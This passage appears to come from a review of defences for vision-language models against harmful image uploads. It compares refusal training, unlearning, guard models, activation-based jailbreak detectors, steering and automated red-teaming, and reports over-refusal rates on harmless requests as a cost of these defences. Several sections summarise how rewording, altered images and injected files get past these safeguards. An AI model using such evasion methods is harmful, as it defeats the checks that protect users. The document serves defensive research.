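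Campbell and colleagues want developers to measure both wrongful refusals and harmful answers, and to judge a user's intent from longer conversations. But attackers can also fake intent. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review, discusses the competition study alongside another in which AI agents could be led to treat a request as legitimate security testing. The review also cautions that these studies don't show that a filter that ignores the user's role must make a particular error at a particular rate.

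Selective access avoids part of this conflict by identifying the user first. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large US technology firms that received early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The number of software flaws they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The study shows how much trusted defenders can gain, but it can't show what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. Students without a security team or an employer to vouch for them are mostly outside the trusted group.

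## Which defences have been tested, and what do they cost?

Developers need defences that work on any upload, whether or not they have verified the user's identity. Researchers have tested many such defences. The usual drawbacks are more refusals of harmless requests, slower answers and poorer image understanding.

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) combines 15 defences and 13 kinds of attack in one toolkit and reports experiments on 18 VLMs, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL. Some defences greatly reduced harmful answers but made the models less helpful, while others kept the models helpful but left weaknesses. The researchers scored each answer for harmfulness, how closely it matched the request and how much detail it gave. Attack success rate (ASR) alone may not distinguish a model that declines an attack from one that has become vague about everything.

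### Training the model on images

The most direct defence is to train the model on harmful requests with images, paired with refusals, and on harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. VLGuard, a 2024 dataset, is commonly used for this.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, trained the older open model LLaVA 1.5 on VLGuard and tested it on other requests from the same dataset, first as written and then slightly reworded. The table also gives the model's accuracy on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images.

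| Version of LLaVA 1.5 7B | ASR, original wording | ASR, reworded | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Harmless requests refused, reworded | TextVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 58.2% |
| Trained on refusals | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% | 57.8% |
| Unlearning | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 56.9% |

Small changes in wording undid much of the protection from refusal training and also made the model refuse harmless requests, because it had partly learned to react to superficial features of the training questions. With the original wording, refusal training seems to work almost perfectly and have very few downsides.

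The model did worse on another dataset, SPA-VL, even without rewording. Attacks there succeeded 14.3% of the time, and the model refused 68.7% of harmless requests, up from 14.7% before the training.

The last row of the table shows an alternative called unlearning, which doesn't teach the model to refuse. One version trains the model to replace its internal representation of a harmful request with a meaningless one, by minimising

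‖M(x) − c · v‖²

Here M(x) is the model's internal representation of the request x, v is a fixed random list of numbers and c sets the size of v. A second term in the training keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary tasks close to the original. The method lowered accuracy by about one or two points on most of the image benchmarks.

The unlearned model gave irrelevant answers to 94% of the harmful requests and refused only 5%. If it wrongly treated a student's hacking slide as a harmful request, the student might get a confident answer about something else, which is harder to recognise as a safety measure than a refusal.

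Defences have similar side effects on newer models. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three defences on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. After VLGuard training, the models refused about 9 to 11% of harmless image questions. With a defensive prompt, which needs no training, they refused 25 or 26%. With the paper's own method, they refused about 3%.

For that method, the researchers generated 700 threatening images about AI risk and trained the models on 4,200 neutral questions and answers about them, such as what the image shows. The training data contained no refusals or safety labels. The researchers believe that repeated exposure to threatening images makes a model more cautious in general, but this is still a hypothesis. The low refusal rate may have a simpler cause, since this training consisted entirely of answering questions about alarming images,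 which is close to what a student asking about a hacking slide wants the model to do.

*Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) examines whether developers need carefully collected harmful images. The study found that refusals in the training data mattered more than harmful content. Data with refusals but without those images would be cheaper to produce, but the trained models were worse at describing images, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a slide summarised.

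Safety training can also miss harms that differ from its examples. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested three established training methods on everyday risks. Qwen2.5-VL improved by only about 1%, and the training led to more refusals in safe situations.

Reinforcement learning may work better than training models to copy example answers. Qu and colleagues rewarded models for correctly identifying unsafe concepts in images, and calculated the rewards from the models' responses without people ranking them. This worked better than ordinary fine-tuning and preserved the models' general abilities. However, the study tested whether models recognise unsafe content, not how they decide what to do about it.

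### Can text-only safety training be enough?

In older experiments by Lee and colleagues, typed safety examples barely reduced harmful answers to requests in images. Newer models keep more of their refusals when a request moves from text to an image, and Qwen3-VL-32B keeps almost all of them. Its developer may have used image examples as well, so this doesn't prove that text-only training was enough.

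Text-based refusals work less well when the harmful meaning depends on both the typed message and the image. In *MMAligner*, Zhang and colleagues found that refusals by four open models fell by an average of 31.61% when the same intent came through a combination of text and image. Text-only training is therefore more promising for a screenshot of a plainly worded request than for a picture that changes the meaning of a typed question.

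Strong reactions to written words have a cost too. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* paired harmless typed queries with images of harmful text:

| Model | Harmless queries refused, typed only | Harmless queries refused, with an image of harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 54.5% |

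Qwen3-VL-32B, whose refusals carried over well from text to images, also refused more than half of the harmless queries that came with an image containing harmful text. Lecture slides are usually less alarming than the text in this test, so students would probably see fewer refusals.

### Turning the image into text first

A developer can run OCR on the slide, or have a VLM caption it, and pass the resulting text to a text filter. Jia and colleagues include a 2024 variant, ECSO, in which the model moderates itself by processing the question again as text alone.

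An OCR transcript omits any harmful content that is in the picture but not in the text. A caption may mention the picture, but it could give only the slide's topic and omit the commands, as in "a slide about network scanning".

A model may also answer worse from extracted text than from the image, as GPT-5.2 did in the maths tests. A developer can avoid this by using the extracted text only for the safety check and still giving the main model the image, but this adds a step to every upload.

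Few studies have tested caption-based detection on current models. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six detectors, including a caption-based one called MirrorCheck. The paper measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing would get 0.5. MirrorCheck did little better than guessing, averaging 0.50 to 0.60 on three open models, and it was slow, taking 2 to 3 seconds per input.

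That is a poor result for captions, but it isn't a fair test of OCR. MirrorCheck tries to detect tampered images by generating a new picture from the caption and comparing it with the original. Passing a transcript to a text filter, which MirrorCheck never does, could work much better on an ordinary slide with clear lettering.

### Guard models that take images and text

A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model, and some guards can check the slide and the typed request together.

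*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports results for a guard with 8 billion parameters. Its average F1 score on seven tasks with images and text was 79.7%, which was 4.1 points above the best competing guard with a complete set of results. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful items that the guard flags:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If precision and recall were both 80%, the guard would miss one in five harmful items, and one in five of the items it flagged would be harmless. An F1 score alone doesn't show whether missed items or false flags are more common.

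The guard also scored 83.7% on four text-only tasks, 1.2 points above the strongest text-only guard, although it was trained without text-only examples. A developer may therefore be able to use one guard for both typed messages and screenshots without losing accuracy on typed messages. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 83.0% on the same tasks, so a smaller, cheaper guard may be nearly as good on text.

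Guards work less well against people who are trying to get past them. In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service did not change the attack success rate on three Qwen3-VL models, and two guards that read images lowered it by only 3 to 9 percentage points. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) found that attackers can also alter harmless images so that guards flag them as unsafe.

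A guard also has to process the slide separately from the main model. The developer can make the student wait until the guard finishes, or run both at once and risk showing part of an answer that the guard later rejects.

### Reading the model's internal states

Detectors that use the model's activations avoid much of this extra work. Liang and colleagues wanted one that would recognise attacks it had never encountered, so they left attacks out of its training data. They built it in these steps:

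1. They gave a VLM harmless and plainly harmful requests, each with a matching image, and recorded its activations at every layer.
2. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability that the request was harmful.
3. They kept the layers whose classifiers were at least 90% accurate, and combined those probabilities into a list, S.
4. They trained a small network, called an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild the lists from harmless requests only.

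The autoencoder becomes good at rebuilding the patterns that harmless requests produce. When a request produces an unfamiliar pattern, the rebuilt list Ŝ differs more from the original, and the detector flags the request if the error exceeds a threshold τ:

‖Ŝ − S‖² > τ

The classifiers needed only 100 pairs of harmless and harmful requests for training, and the autoencoder needed 320 harmless requests. Training both took 14 seconds.

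The researchers tested the detector on six kinds of attack. The table gives the average AUROC, followed by the share of attacks the detector caught when allowed to flag 1% of harmless inputs.

| Model | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.982 | 48.7% | 0.25 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.984 | 76.4% | 0.62 s |
| CogVLM | 0.971 | 71.7% | 0.34 s |

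The detector had an AUROC of 0.98, but it missed between a quarter and half of the attacks when set to raise few false alarms. It missed every attack of one kind on all three models. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including thresholds a developer couldn't use because they would flag far too many harmless requests.

For everyday use, Liang and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores for a set of harmless inputs, so about one in ten of those inputs would exceed it. The detector's F1 scores at this setting were high, at 0.92 to 0.95, but a 10% false-alarm rate could still affect many students.

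Harmless computer science questions from a university-level benchmark scored, on average, close to ordinary harmless inputs and far below attacks, which is somewhat reassuring for technical courses. But one harmless request to write code that would reproduce a figure scored higher than an actual attack. The researchers didn't test hacking lectures, where harmless and harmful requests would be harder to separate.

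The detector was fast compared with the alternatives. JailGuard, which generates answers to several altered versions of each input, took 15 to 21 seconds and had an average AUROC below 0.6 on all three models. Two other detectors that use the model's internal workings, GradSafe and HiddenDetect, were much better than the caption-based method but inconsistent. GradSafe was nearly perfect on some attacks and worse than guessing on others.

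*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, an October 2025 version of the same work, reported a nearly perfect average AUROC of 0.9999 on all three models, with five kinds of attack. On one attack in both versions, the score for CogVLM fell from 1.0000 in the October version to 0.8798 in the later one. The change in test data probably explains much of the fall, because the competing detectors' scores changed too. JailGuard's average on LLaVA, for example, dropped from 0.73 to 0.48.

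### Adjusting the model while it answers

Besides detecting suspicious requests, a developer can make the model more likely to refuse them by changing its activations, which is called steering. Steering needs no retraining, but it needs access to the model's internals, so a university that uses a commercial chat assistant can't do it.

*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) compares several defences that act while the model runs. The researchers tested them on Qwen2-VL-7B with six categories of harmful request, including malware. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 49.4% without a defence, 44.5% with CoCA (an older method), 14.8% with ShiftDC and 4.7% with the researchers' own method. The requests were the same in each test, but they came from a fixed public benchmark and weren't adapted to get past the defences.

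Steering based on text examples can work even for video. D'Incà and colleagues report that their method increased Qwen3-VL's refusals of video jailbreaks by 59.4% without any multimodal safety data.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* is a more demanding comparison. It tested four possible defences and a random control on four families of models, keeping every change to the activations the same size. The control matters because any large enough change might prevent harmful answers simply by making the model's answers worse in general.

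No defence was best on every model family at both restoring refusals and keeping the model useful. Correcting the general shift that images cause worked best on LLaVA 1.5 and Pixtral 12B, and it was the only method whose effect on usefulness stayed within measurement noise on every family. On Qwen2.5-VL, an instruction to ignore the image worked best. That instruction is easy to add, but a student who asks for a summary of a slide needs the model to look at it.

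### Checking the answer

Some output checks block answers they classify as harmful. Jia and colleagues also describe a two-stage version, in which one model detects harm and another rewrites the answer to remove it. A rewritten answer could be more useful to a student than a refusal if it keeps the lesson.

Responses aren't necessarily easier for a guard to judge than inputs. *SafeAtlas-VL* reports an average F1 of 77.7% for its guard on responses and 80.6% on inputs. The tasks differ, so the gap may not mean much.

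A reasoning model's working also needs checking, since it may contain harmful details that the final answer leaves out. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter checker that receives the question, the reasoning and the answer together. It was 88.9% accurate on one text-only safety dataset and 89.6% on another, slightly below a specialised text-only checker. Those scores show that it handles text well, but they don't measure its performance on screenshots.

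Holding back a short summary until the check finishes may cause a barely noticeable delay. With a long reasoning trace, the student could wait much longer, and the developer pays to process all the text a second time.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Most results so far come from fixed sets of requests. A fixed set is useful for comparing defences because each is tested on the same requests, but it tends to make them look stronger than they are.

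One reason is that the training and test examples often resemble each other, so a model can score well by learning patterns in the dataset, such as its typical phrasing, without learning what makes a request harmful. Chen and colleagues showed this with their rewording test.

A fixed test also usually gives the attacker only one try. The 55% attack success rate (ASR) for the refusal-trained model is the share of attacks in which at least one of three rewordings worked. With one rewording the rate was roughly a quarter, and with many more it approached 90%. An ASR is hard to interpret unless the researchers say how many attempts they allowed.

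An adaptive test also lets the attacker learn from each failure. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated attacker that refined its attacks one after another with one that made the same number of independent attempts. Refinement succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

Liang and colleagues tested their detector on six previously unseen attacks, but the test was not adaptive because nobody had designed those attacks to defeat it. They acknowledge that a future attacker might deliberately manipulate the internal signals the detector depends on.

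The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill, so a defence that withstands a weak attacker may still fail against a better one.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI uses adaptive attacks in training as well as testing. Its language model GPT-Red learns to attack other models while they learn to resist it. Wallace and colleagues argue that fixed collections of attacks are too small for training, since a model can overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to new attacks.

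In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal and a place to insert its attack, such as a file that the defending model will open. It can try several versions on the defender before submitting one, and automated checks reject attacks that break the rules of the exercise. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

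OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. After training against it, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI also tested for over-refusal and says the model's normal capabilities were unaffected, but the announcement gives no refusal rates.

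The main cost is computing power. Wallace and colleagues used about as much as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, so most developers of open models could not afford to use the method.

These results concern prompt injection, not a user's own harmful requests. The researchers list jailbreaks on cyber risks as a problem they want to solve, but the attacks they describe come through a changed file or tool response, and they don't describe tests with images.

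OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra. In an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, with up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate of prompt injections was 8.5% on Astra and 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles more harmful requests safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones. That would make it safer without the usual increase in refusals of students' harmless requests.

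OpenAI doesn't mention images in its account of Astra's jailbreak tests, and its separate image test doesn't include an attacker who changes the picture after a refusal. The published results therefore don't show how well Astra's training against attackers carries over to screenshots.

### What a good check would do with 10,000 slides

Even an accurate check can flag far more students than attackers, because harmful uploads are likely to be rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 uploaded slides are harmful, and a check catches 95% of harmful slides and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It would flag about 200 harmless slides and 9 or 10 harmful ones. These numbers are assumed, and the check's accuracy is better than many of the results above.

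- Harmful uploads flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless uploads flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8

The check would flag 9 or 10 harmful uploads and about 200 harmless ones. Only about 4.5% of its flags would be correct:

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 199.8) ≈ 0.045

The same check would look much better in a typical experiment, but only because a larger share of the inputs would be harmful. Liang and colleagues, for example, used 400 harmless inputs and, for most attacks, a similar number of harmful ones. On 400 of each, the check would flag 380 harmful inputs and 8 harmless ones, so 98% of its flags would be correct.

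In the example with 10,000 slides, half of the flags would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to about 0.1% and just as many harmful uploads were still caught.

A developer can wrongly block fewer students by sending flagged uploads to a second check instead of blocking them immediately. If the second check had the same accuracy and made independent mistakes, about 9 harmful uploads and 4 harmless ones would remain flagged. Real checks are likely to share some mistakes, since a harmless slide full of attack terms could mislead both, so more than 4 students would probably be wrongly blocked.
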